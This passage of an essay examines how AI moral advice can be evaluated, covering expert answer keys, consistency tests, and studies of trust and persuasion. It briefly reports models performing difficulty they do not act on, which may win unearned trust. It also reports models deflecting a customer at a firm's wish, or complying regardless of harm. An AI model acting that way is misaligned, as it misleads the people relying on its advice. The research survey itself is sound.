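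Kilov and colleagues also collected answers from 12 professional philosophers. They recruited them through their professional networks, looking for expertise in analytic moral philosophy, and picked the best of three answers to each case. The assessors, 586 Prolific users who mostly lived in Britain, did not rate the philosophers significantly above the laypeople on any task. Perhaps philosophical training does little to improve this kind of judgment, which would add to the doubts about ethicists' credentials. But the assessors were laypeople too, and may not have recognized what was better about the philosophers' answers. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because its only standard was what the assessors preferred.

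Kilov and colleagues compared the best of several human answers to each case with each model's first answer, so the human answers set a higher bar than an average person would. But they warn that assessors may have responded to differences in style, that a poor answer to an early task affected the later ones, and that all their cases were about personal relationships. The experiments are some evidence for the parity claim as it applies to everyday dilemmas that someone has already described clearly.

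### Marks for reasoning

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a key that lists the points good reasoning about a case should include or avoid, without specifying a correct verdict. They looked for people with a doctorate related to moral philosophy or equivalent experience, and recruited 53. About 64 per cent had a doctorate, counting law degrees, and more than half were from the United States. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) acknowledge in a summary for the data company Scale AI, also titled *MoReBench*, that most of the recruits came from Western countries.

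For each case, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria and gave each a weight, from −3 for something that would badly damage an answer to +3 for something critically important. A second expert reviewed the list. Chiu and colleagues then used an AI model, GPT-oss-120b, to judge which criteria each answer met. They chose it because it was nearly as accurate as the best judge they tried, a version of GPT-5, and cost $1.91 to run on their trial set, compared with $156 for GPT-5.

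The 14 tested models met about 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those for *logical process*, which means explaining how conflicting considerations bear on one another. In one case, students rely too much on an AI chess tutor, but reducing its help might make them lose a tournament. GPT-5 mini identified this trade-off and based its reasoning on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned that the tutor could get in the way of learning, but its proposed solution didn't take this into account.

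Chiu and colleagues also tested whether the criteria favoured one side of a dilemma. Experts wrote the best reasoning they could for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, not a significant difference. This counts in the criteria's favour, but it means that Adler and Brandt would get about the same score if they reasoned equally well, so the score couldn't support a claim about which of them was right.

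The experts' scores are also low for a test that experts wrote. When Zhu and Lazar marked models' answers to the public cases against the original criteria, average scores ranged from about 63 to 75 out of 100. The experts wrote only about 500 words per case, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so the models' higher scores are weak evidence that they reasoned better. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) adds that such scoring may reward a model for listing considerations it never uses and penalize one that reasons without spelling out each step.

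Anyone who relies on MoReBench has to trust its experts' judgment of how much each consideration matters, because that judgment determines the weights in the key. Their training, like Adler's doctorate, is only weak evidence that their judgment is good. The second expert's review helps only to the extent that the two experts don't share blind spots.

### Applying a principle

Kierans and colleagues distinguish two skills they think researchers often confuse. A model solves the *moral value problem* if it can predict how people in some population would answer a moral question. It solves the *moral norm problem* if it can derive a verdict from the principles of a given moral theory, with a valid justification. A model might predict that most people would condemn a certain lie but be unable to work out what a Kantian should say about it, or the other way round.

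Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) built a small benchmark for the second skill, which they describe as preliminary, in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* An AI model, Qwen3.7-Max, restated arguments from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics as premises and conclusions. A single human reviewer then rejected about a third of them as unfaithful, invalid or trivial. So ethicists supplied the arguments, but one model and one person decided which to include and how to word them.

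The researchers gave a model the premises and asked for the conclusion, or gave it the conclusion and asked for the premises. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers against the key. Its grades agreed only moderately with a human grader's, at about 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

They scored answers by F1, which combines *precision*, the share of the model's answers that are in the key, with *recall*, the share of the key that the model found:

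F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve models scored only between 0.39 and 0.51. When Kierans and colleagues read Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning, they found that it was losing many marks because of the form of its answers. If the answer key contains one conclusion and a model lists four, including the right one, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. If the key's conclusion has two parts and the model gives them as separate conclusions, it could score 0 even though both are correct.

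The researchers changed the instructions and tested five models again. Telling the models how many premises to supply raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.52 to 0.68. A short explanation of what counts as an argument raised three models' scores by 0.07 to 0.11, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed about the same. With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, but these scores are inflated because the best result was picked afterwards. With the same improved instructions for every model, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

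Removing the encyclopedia passage barely lowered the scores, and often raised them. The arguments are famous and were apparently in the models' training data, so the test partly measures memory. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a good score wouldn't show that a model can apply a theory to a new case, and they don't know how well human experts would do. A larger version with unfamiliar arguments might be a good test of what Mintz-Woo calls weak moral expertise, the ability to work out what each serious position implies. It couldn't support the expertise claim, because it wouldn't test which position is true.

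### Noticing moral content

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) tested the narrower skill of noticing whether a text expresses a moral concern. They used the categories of psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Their standard was the labels that nearly 700 people had given to more than 100,000 texts in three earlier projects. These labels came from 23 trained annotators for the tweets, six trained coders for the Reddit comments, and 654 crowd workers for the passages from news stories.

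These people often disagreed. Skorski and Landowska estimated the true labels and each person's reliability together, rather than just counting votes. The method works out which labels are probably true, gives more weight to the people who tend to get them right, and recalculates. The probability that a label is true for a given text is proportional to how common the label is, multiplied by the probability of each annotator's answer if that label were true. The calculation starts by weakly assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong. We needed a similar assumption to learn anything about two advisers from how often they agree.

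Skorski and Landowska then treated each of three models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, as one more annotator. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average they missed 19 per cent of the moral content, compared with 53 per cent for the humans, but wrongly identified it in 16 per cent of the texts that had none, compared with 10 per cent for the humans.

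The top quarter is not always a high standard. The crowd workers' average accuracy on the news passages was about 63 per cent, when guessing would have given 50. On the Reddit comments the models were compared with only six people, and DeepSeek and Llama ranked below most of them on fairness. Detecting the moral values a text expresses is also far from judging well. Someone who labels a post about protecting the sanctity of marriage as expressing sanctity is correct whatever her own views are, and whether or not the post is right about marriage. Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, a news article about the study, answers no, and adds that the researchers are building a platform that would let banks, universities and other organizations measure how well their models detect moral content. Such measurements could support a claim that a model is morally sensitive,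 as a good adviser must be, but not that its advice is good.

The researchers showed an independent expert posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and the expert sided with the model in most cases. In one post, the writer asks whether President Macron should get rid of "the Algerian dictator" and complains that France did little for the uprisings of 2010 to 2012. The annotators found no moral language in it, but Claude found care, fairness and authority. Without the expert, disagreements like this would have looked like the model's mistakes.

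### When the candidate judges better than its examiners

A candidate loses marks whenever it disagrees with the key, even when the key is wrong. That is why the model that was right 95 per cent of the time scored only about 82 per cent against a key that was right 85 per cent of the time. The score would be the same if the model were right 85 per cent of the time and the key 95 per cent, but the model would then be right in 23 per cent of the disagreements instead of 77 per cent. An examiner therefore can't tell from a score of 82 per cent whether the model judges better or worse than the people who wrote the key.

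Something like this may be happening in MoReBench. Zhu and Lazar had models write criteria for the same cases as the experts, and three leading models' lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of the experts' points. Across 11 models and 100 cases, they counted 5,748 instances of a point that only the model made and 2,542 of a point that only the expert made, even though they had chosen cases that favoured the experts. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the dilemma, and Zhu and Lazar admit that these may not all be moral considerations. But 185 concerned deception or manipulation, compared with 23 of the experts' extra points. Some of the models' extra points are probably things the experts should have thought of, and others are probably padding. We can't use the experts' key to sort them, and Zhu and Lazar's own sorting relied partly on GPT-5.4.

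*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) treats it as inevitable that the ethics of an AI far more capable than humans would diverge from ours. Nobody has shown that, but if an AI did become a much better moral judge than we are, its score against human verdicts might fall as it improved. The score would also fall if the AI were getting worse, so we couldn't tell from the score alone which was happening.

Examiners could avoid the problem by scoring a model only on easy cases. Snoswell and colleagues accept that there is something like ground truth in extreme cases, and if a model disagrees with everyone about one of these, it is probably wrong. Examiners could make this safer by using only cases on which people from rival traditions, such as Adler and Brandt, agree. Such scores can support the safety claim and the part of the parity claim that concerns easy cases, but not the expertise claim, because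 a model that only repeats common sense would get full marks. They may also mislead if the agreement is mistaken, as agreement about slavery once was in some societies.

Blind review also works on the disputed cases. Reviewers read the reasons for the model's answer and for the key's answer, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. Suppose they choose the correct side 70 per cent of the time. If the model is right in 77 per cent of its disagreements with the key, reviewers will choose its answer in about 61 per cent of them. If it is right in only 23 per cent, they will choose its answer in about 39 per cent. A hundred disagreements would usually be enough to tell the two situations apart. But reviewers who do no better than chance would choose the model's answer half the time in both situations, and reviewers who share the mistakes in the key would tend to confirm them.

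The reviewers might also side with the model 61 per cent of the time because it argues more persuasively than the people who wrote the answer key. Kilov and colleagues suggest matching the styles by having models rephrase the human answers, or people rephrase the models' answers. This would deal with differences in fluency, but a clever arguer could still find more persuasive reasons for a false conclusion than an honest person finds for a true one. A third party could also write the best case for each answer, as the hospital chaplain could for Helen's family.

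Blind review seems good enough to support the parity claim, since reviewers can compare a model's reasoning with that of decent adults on the kinds of cases those adults handle. It can support the expertise claim only for cases like that of the mother with cancer, in which people who wouldn't have found the best answer can recognize it when they hear the reasons. Extending the claim to cases like Helen's would require assuming, as her family had to assume about Adler and Brandt, that skill in the first kind of case carries over to the second.

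Examiners could also change the answer key when a model gives them a good reason to. In effect, Skorski and Landowska's expert did this for the posts whose moral content the annotators had missed. A model that repeatedly changed its examiners' minds could earn their trust the way Scott, the academic adviser in Nguyen's example, earned his student's trust.

To do this fairly, the examiners would have to reopen some cases where they and the model agreed. If they reopened only the disagreements, the model's score could only go up, and any mistakes they shared with it would stay in the key. They would also have to check that the new key still separated good candidates from bad ones. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote the MoReBench criteria, the score gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, shrank from about three points to about one.

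People don't always have good reasons for changing or keeping their moral views. In interviews reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants who learned only that an AI disagreed with their moral verdict tended to think it was mistaken because its developers hadn't trained it enough. Participants who also saw the AI's reasoning were sometimes more receptive. One had considered an act categorically wrong, but the AI described the situation as ambiguous and suggested that saving five people could be right. Another said that the AI might know more about morality than they did. Examiners with these attitudes could dismiss an AI's real insight as a sign of poor training, or accept its mistake because they think it might know more than they do.

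Examiners could reduce both risks by writing down the reason for each proposed change and showing it to colleagues who don't know where it came from. If the colleagues often accepted the model's reasons and seldom accepted reasons from other sources, that would be the best evidence for the expertise claim that any of these methods can provide. The evidence would still cover only questions on which examiners can recognize a better answer. If the model argued that Helen's family may stop the feeding, examiners who agreed with Adler would probably find its reasons convincing and those who agreed with Brandt probably would not, so the examiners would have no agreed answer to mark it against.

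## Tests of consistency and reasoning that assume no moral verdicts

Examiners who have no agreed answer key can still compare a model's answers with each other. Suppose Helen's sister describes the case to a chatbot, and it answers that the family must stop the feeding. Her brother then describes the same facts in his own words, and it answers that they must continue. At least one of these answers is wrong, and examiners can tell this without knowing what the family should do.

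*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) sets out this reasoning for AI systems whose answers people cannot check, such as a program that evaluates chess positions better than any human. The examiner needs a rule for how the right answers to related questions must fit together. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, even if the examiner can't tell which. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that the rule is true and that the questions have right answers, both of which are easier to defend in chess than in ethics.

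### Rankings that go in circles

One such rule is *transitivity*. If lying to a patient is worse than missing his appointment, and missing his appointment is worse than being curt with him, then lying to him is worse than being curt. If someone accepts the first two judgments but thinks curtness is worse than lying, no ranking of the three acts fits all her judgments.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for such circles: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model read one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, grouped in sets of seven. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. One set includes a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats, a professor who gives a student a bad grade because he dislikes him, and a woman who sprays graffiti on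 the courthouse steps. The model saw two wrongs at a time, covering all 21 pairs in a set, and had to answer "1" or "2" to show which was worse. Six sets of wrongs, two orders of presentation and five models gave 60 complete sets of choices.

For each pair, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer. Under their loosest standard, a set passes if some ranking of the seven wrongs matches the model's more probable answer on every pair, however small the margin. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed. When they required a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, only 8 passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Under a different standard, 13 passed. It lets a model switch between several rankings, as a person torn between moral outlooks might, provided that each ranking is transitive.

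Passing 36 times out of 60 is much better than chance. There are 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking, because one circle among the seven wrongs is enough to fail. A model that answered at random would pass the loosest standard about once in 400 tries, so the models' choices clearly have some structure.

The effect of presentation order is more damaging. In 26 of 30 comparisons, showing the same pairs in reverse order changed the model's ranking or the circles in its choices. Grok, for example, ranked a woman who swerves to run over a squirrel as the worst of the seven wrongdoers in one order and as the second least bad in the reverse order.

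Averages can hide this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people rank them. But these average rankings matched none of the individual sets. For example, a model might call the traps worse than the grade with probability 0.9, the grade worse than the graffiti with probability 0.9, and the traps worse than the graffiti with probability only 0.4, which makes a circle. With the order reversed, the three probabilities might be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, which makes a circle in the opposite direction. The averages are all 0.65, so the traps, the grade and the graffiti seem to be ranked from worst to least bad, though the model used that ranking in neither order.

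The models answered with reasoning turned off because the method uses the first word of the answer, before any deliberation. A model that thinks first might do better. Wasson and colleagues conclude that the models' choices do not yet have the structure that weighing moral values would produce, except for GPT-5.2, which came close. They add that even a perfect ranking wouldn't show that a model weighs values, since a process with no moral content could produce one.

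### The same case in other words

Rewording tests instead require that two descriptions of the same situation get the same verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged the original posts and edited versions of them. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed the verdict 7.5 per cent of the time. That is little more than noise, because the models changed their verdicts in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when they judged an identical post again. Retelling the dispute from another point of view changed the verdict 24.3 per cent of the time. The form of the request mattered even more, as three ways of asking for a judgment produced the same verdict in only 36 per cent of cases.

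Figures like these put an upper limit on a model's reliability without any answer key. If the change in point of view makes no moral difference, at most one of two different verdicts on the same dispute is right, so models that switch in 24.3 per cent of disputes must be wrong in at least 12 per cent of their verdicts across both versions. The test gives no upper limit on mistakes, because a model that never switched could still be wrong every time.

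Newer models may be steadier. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten reworded pairs. Ten pairs are too few to show much, because the true rates could easily be 20 points lower. Kilov and colleagues ran a larger test of eight models, adding distracting stories, irrelevant details or unrelated conversations to 1,000 cases and asking each model which features mattered morally. The number of features the models listed changed, but the content of their lists stayed much the same. A program compared the lists for similarity of meaning, so nobody had to judge whether any list was good. This result is compatible with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's, because a model can name the same features twice and weigh them differently.

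### Answers that ought to change

A model that told every family to stop the feeding would pass any rewording test, so examiners also need to test changes to the case that should affect the answer. A good adviser would take it into account if someone found a letter in which Helen asked never to be fed through a tube, but not if the hospital moved her to another ward.

Libert and colleagues built both requirements into their three simulated jobs. They wrote each situation in five wordings at five levels of seriousness. A model has *verdict stability* if it acts the same way whatever the wording. It has *monotonicity* if its behaviour moves in only one direction as the stakes rise. For example, a model monitoring a chemical leak may begin to intervene once the leak threatens a school, but it shouldn't go back to waiting when the threat gets worse. A model has *decisiveness* if its runs don't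 split evenly between opposite actions. Sometimes extra information settles the conflict, so that everyone affected prefers one option and everyone in authority permits it. A model has *Pareto viability* if it then chooses that option.

The overall score for a job is the geometric mean of its four scores, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Averaged over the three jobs, the nine models' scores ranged from 0.53 (GPT-5.4) to 0.75 (Kimi K2.6). Eight of the nine models each had at least one job in which rewording alone changed how often they took an action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Libert and colleagues conclude that none of the models has a coherent policy across the three jobs, and that it may not yet be possible to meaningfully align AI agents of this kind with anyone's values.

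Three invented situations are a narrow basis for that general conclusion, but a 99-point swing is a good reason not to use that model for that job. Libert and colleagues leave open whether the models have settled policies that wording obscures or no underlying policies. We could not find out by averaging a model's behaviour over many wordings, because the average can look orderly even if the model has no underlying policy.

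The scoring does not assume that either action is right. In one of the jobs, a customer of a financial firm asks what the firm does with his data, and the firm would rather refer him to its online policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered him directly, while Kimi K2.6 followed the firm's wishes 85 to 90 per cent of the time. They scored 0.81 and 0.80 respectively. On the chemical leak, several smaller models did what the engineer on site asked regardless of how much harm was at stake. They also scored highly, because monotonicity allows a model not to respond to the stakes at all.

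### Defending a verdict

People also test advisers by objecting to their reasons. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) turned this into a test for the same nine models in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. They drew on the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton's catalogue of common patterns of argument and the questions a critic should ask about each. If Brandt argues from the rule that every living person is owed food and water, a critic should ask whether the rule covers feeding through a tube and whether it has exceptions.

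Each model gave verdicts on 200 dilemmas that have no clearly preferred answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the pattern of argument and fitted the critical questions to the case, and the model under test answered them. Claude and GPT-5.4 then judged whether the claims in the model's defence were reasonable to believe, were relevant to the conclusion, and gave enough reason to accept it. They did not score the verdicts. The judges agreed in 89.6 per cent of cases on whether the defence had failed, and a human reviewer settled the rest.

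Most models rarely failed. GPT-5.4 failed on at least one point in 1 per cent of its defences, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 55 per cent. Claude contradicted itself or abandoned its original argument in about 9 per cent of its defences. Most of the weak defences, Claude's included, seem to have lost marks because the model qualified its claims when challenged, with words such as "might" and "perhaps". Henselmans and colleagues point out that their scoring cannot show whether a model was right to back down, which they regard as a moral question. Qualifying a claim may be the wisest response to a case like Helen's, and a test that penalizes it favours advisers who never back down, although the researchers did not intend this.

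The marks also depend on what the judges find reasonable to believe. A judge who rejects the rule that every living person is owed food and water will mark Brandt down before the questioning starts. Two AI judges may have learned from much the same text, so they could agree because they share an outlook.

GPT-5.4 had the best defences of the nine models but the lowest score for coherent behaviour, so a model can be good at defending whichever answer the wording of a question produces. Each model whose reasoning the researchers could read also used one pattern of argument to reach its verdict and another to justify it in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. A justification that survives criticism may not contain the reasons that led to the verdict, so this test doesn't rule out imitation of moral reasoning. Henselmans and colleagues see the test partly as a minimal filter that catches defences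 which contradict themselves or rest on false premises.

### The consistent fanatic

An adviser could believe that only members of his own church matter and still reason consistently. If he ranks every wrong by how much it harms them, his rankings never go in circles. Rewording a case doesn't change his judgment, because he always asks who belongs to the church. He responds to rising stakes when church members bear them, and after a lifetime of argument he can answer every objection from premises he holds sincerely.

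He would also satisfy Pareto viability. If everyone affected prefers an option, the members of his church prefer it too, so he will choose it. The condition rules out only a fanatic who would hurt outsiders even when doing so also hurt his own people, or a model too rigid to respond to what anyone wants. The result also depends on whom the examiner counts as affected. For example, an examiner in a slaveholding society who consulted only free people could have found that everyone agreed.

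AI models, like fanatics, can be consistently wrong. Zhang and Gondara (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave models from two leading families financial questions with known answers and varied how they put each question. Sixty per cent of the wrong answers were highly consistent, and in more than three quarters of those, or nearly half of all the wrong answers, the model gave the same answer to every version. In finance, an examiner can find these mistakes by looking up the answers.

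### Moral judgments inside the rules

Each rule also has some moral content. Suppose one version of Helen's case says that the tube is already in place, and another says that the doctors are asking whether to insert it. Adler thinks this makes no difference. A third adviser thinks that a family may decline to start tube feeding but that removing a tube is killing. If the examiner treats the two versions as the same case, the third adviser fails for holding a view that many thoughtful people hold. If the examiner expects the difference to change the answer, Adler fails. Kierans and colleagues observe that current approaches offer no general method for deciding which features of a situation are morally relevant.

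Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits show how easily an examiner can misjudge whether a change is morally relevant. They classed some additions as persuasion cues that leave the underlying conflict unchanged. In one, the narrator admits that he has reacted this way before. The models tended to blame him more after reading it, and so would many sensible people, because repeated bad behavior is worse than a single lapse. Even a change in point of view may matter, because someone who hears about a quarrel from one of the parties has more reason to wonder what was left out than someone who hears about it from an outsider.

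Examiners can avoid these disputes by changing only details that nobody thinks matter, such as which ward Helen is in. Ordinary moral judgment is enough to recognize such details.

Some moral outlooks reject the demand for a ranking. Wasson and colleagues note that a ranking requires every pair of options to be comparable, as well as transitivity, and their instructions force the model to pick one wrong from each pair. Suppose an adviser thinks that betraying a friend and desecrating a grave are bad in ways nobody can compare. She thinks neither is worse, but she doesn't think they are equally bad either, because then two betrayals would be worse than the desecration, and she thinks they aren't. If she has to choose, she will always call two betrayals worse than one, but her other choices will be close to random. She might pick one betrayal as worse than the desecration 55% of the time, and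 the desecration as worse than two betrayals 55% of the time. Her choices would then form a cycle, and she would fail even the loosest standard because she couldn't answer that the two wrongs are incomparable.

Decisiveness has a similar problem. If two patients have equal claims to the last ventilator, many people would think it fair to toss a coin. Libert and colleagues calculate decisiveness as 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is how often the model chooses a given option, averaged over the levels of seriousness. A model that tosses a coin has a p of 0.5 and scores 0, while a model that always chooses the patient whose name comes first alphabetically scores 1.

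People who accept coin tosses will also say that one of two opposite answers need not be a mistake, since both options may be permissible. But if both were permissible in Helen's case, the chatbot was wrong both when it told her sister that they must stop and when it told her brother that they must continue. And whatever the truth about Helen, advice that would have been reversed if the family had phrased the question differently gives them no reason to do either.

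### Ruling out and ruling in

Failing a well-chosen consistency test is therefore much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose a model is right on 70 per cent of the questions a hospital cares about. Suppose too that 95 per cent of its right answers stay the same when someone rewords the question, and that 60 per cent of its wrong answers do, as in Zhang and Gondara's financial tests. If an answer stays the same, the probability that it is right is

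(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.79

If the answer changes, the probability that the original was right is

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.23

So a steady answer raises the hospital's confidence from 70 to 79 per cent, and an unsteady one lowers it to 23. The rise depends on knowing that the model is usually right. If it were right only 30 per cent of the time, a steady answer would still probably be wrong. Kilov and colleagues likewise rely on earlier comparisons with human answers to establish that the models do well on the original, uncluttered cases before they count stability as evidence of moral sensitivity. At that step, the method still needs the human verdicts it was supposed to replace.

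Helen's family could run a useful test in a few minutes by describing her case to a chatbot in five separate conversations. The facts would stay the same, but a different relative would present them each time, some hoping to stop and some to continue. A model choosing at random between the two answers would give the same one all five times only once in 16 tries on average. If the answer follows the hopes of whoever is asking, the family should disregard it. If it stays the same, they have learned little more than that the model is consistent. Adler and Brandt are consistent too, and they can't both be right.

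A hospital gets more from these tests because it can choose among many models. It can reject those whose advice changes with trivial details, even if its staff have not agreed about feeding tubes. It should compare the models with people on the same pairs of cases, since philosophers also change their answers with the order of the questions, and a model that fails may still be more consistent than a tired relative or a junior doctor. Consistency also makes other evidence more useful, because a model that does well on easy cases in one wording can be expected to do as well in the wordings families use only if wording makes little difference to its answers. Consistency therefore helps to support the safety claim, and to some extent the parity claim, once the hospital has verdicts from another source. For the expertise claim, the tests rule out some candidates but give no reason to prefer any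 of the rest.

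## Popular trust, persuasion and agreement among AI models as evidence

Most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice have no certificate of its competence and don't test its consistency. Suppose Helen's sister finds a chatbot's answer about the tube wise and changes her mind because of it. She then asks two other chatbots, and they give the same answer. Her good impression, her change of mind and the chatbots' agreement are each evidence that the advice is right only if they are more likely when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

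### High ratings

In 2025, Danica Dillion of the University of North Carolina and her colleagues published a widely cited study in *Scientific Reports* of how people rate AI moral advice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other participants. Then 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They preferred GPT-4o's advice to Appiah's on almost every measure except nuance, where they saw no significant difference. Both models are now several generations old, so people might rate current ones higher.

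The raters were no better placed than Helen's sister to know the right answers, and they may have been responding partly to style. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain some of its lead. In an earlier study by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults who didn't know the sources rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, also attributes that result to the way the model writes.

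Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, controlled for style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They also used only dilemmas that the newspaper printed after the model's release, because some of the columns in Dillion's study may have been in GPT-4o's training data. People who compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's without knowing the sources chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. A panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so such experts could clearly prefer either adviser.

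This resembles the blind review that examiners could use when a model disagrees with their answer key, and it gives some support to the parity claim for the kind of problem people send to a newspaper advice column. But Meincke and colleagues asked which advice was more useful. If both advisers tell a man to confess to his wife, the more useful letter may be the one that also suggests how to begin the conversation.

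Ratings are also weaker evidence about a chatbot than about Adler, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. This training can get a chatbot high ratings even if raters often prefer the worse advice. Adler may also try to please the families he advises, but he has had far less practice at it than a chatbot gets in training.

Well-written advice can also contain errors that a reader can't see. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which language models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas even more than people do. The models also systematically favored one of the answers "yes" and "no", which people don't do. Helen's sister could not detect either bias from one answer, because a recommendation to leave things as they are may be sensible. Maier, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that advice can seem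 compelling without being sound.

### Signs of a struggle

People often trust an adviser who seems to find a decision hard. *Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard Allen Lab working paper by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, tests whether AI models that call a choice difficult also choose as if it were. In April 2025 the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 three kinds of choice, 15 times each. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A *routine trade-off* involves only ordinary values, such as higher pay against a shorter commute. A *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other, as when a company can afford either to make its factory safer or to reduce its pollution.

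The models rated the tragic choices about twice as difficult as the taboo ones (4.69 against 2.30 on average). People rate them similarly but divide roughly evenly over which tragic option to take, whereas in 52 of 60 trials the models chose the option that dealt with an immediate danger to people. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models appear to agonize while nearly always favouring one set of values, and that this may earn them trust they don't deserve.

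That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A judge can find a case painful every time she thinks about it and still always decide it the same way. Running one model 15 times is also more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people, so we should expect less variety. The order of the options may have influenced the models too, since the favoured option was always presented first, and in the routine trade-offs they chose the first option 26 times and the second only 3 times. Still, the experiment is a good reason for Helen's sister not to give a chatbot credit for saying that this is a heartbreaking decision, because such sentences are easy to produce and don't show that the difficulty affected the answer.

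### What changes people's minds

People's ratings of an adviser are a poor guide to whether they will follow the advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas, such as whether a man who has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200 may sell it online for $300. GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favour of each choice. Participants read one passage and believed it came either from ChatGPT or from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but his supposed advice influenced them no more than the AI's. Wolff also found, in a doctoral dissertation at Regensburg, that human and AI advice were about equally persuasive.

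In their next experiment, Landes and colleagues varied the adviser's track record. Participants first asked a chatbot about problems of their own choosing, and the researchers had told it to give half of them useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. Participants who got useless advice rated the chatbot far lower than the others did, but when it then advised them about the laptop or a used car, it changed their judgments about as much as it changed the others'. So they ignored its track record, which Goldman considers perhaps the best evidence a novice can have. The record was short and came from other kinds of question, but it was bad enough to make a careful person hesitate.

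In the last experiment, the chatbot told all the participants to choose the selfish option, but its reasons varied. Some participants read sensible reasons, others read only the recommendation and a restatement of the problem, and the rest read that laptops can become sentient and may resent a low price. The recommendation was as persuasive without reasons as with sensible ones. The absurd reasons moved people about seven points away from the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Landes and colleagues infer that people accept moral advice that seems good enough and examine it further only if something in it is obviously wrong.

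If Helen's sister changed her mind that way, the change shows only that the advice contained nothing ridiculous. The student's changes of mind were good evidence about his adviser Scott because the student recognized good reasons, and the sister's change of mind does not show that she recognized one.

The same experiments show that one model can move people toward opposite answers. In the second experiment, when the chatbot had a good record, advice to be selfish moved judgments about 18 points toward the selfish option, and advice to be generous moved them about 6 points toward the generous one. Most participants already leaned toward generosity, so they had less room to move that way. But if keeping the promise to the uncle is right, the model was at least as persuasive when its advice was wrong. Its persuasive power has limits, though. In Wolff's work on dilemmas about sacrificing one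 person to save others, advice to respect moral rules changed people's choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect.

### Persuasive enough for any answer

Goldman infers that an expert who always has a reply probably knows more than one who doesn't. This assumes that it is hard to keep finding replies without knowing the subject well, but language models make it easy.

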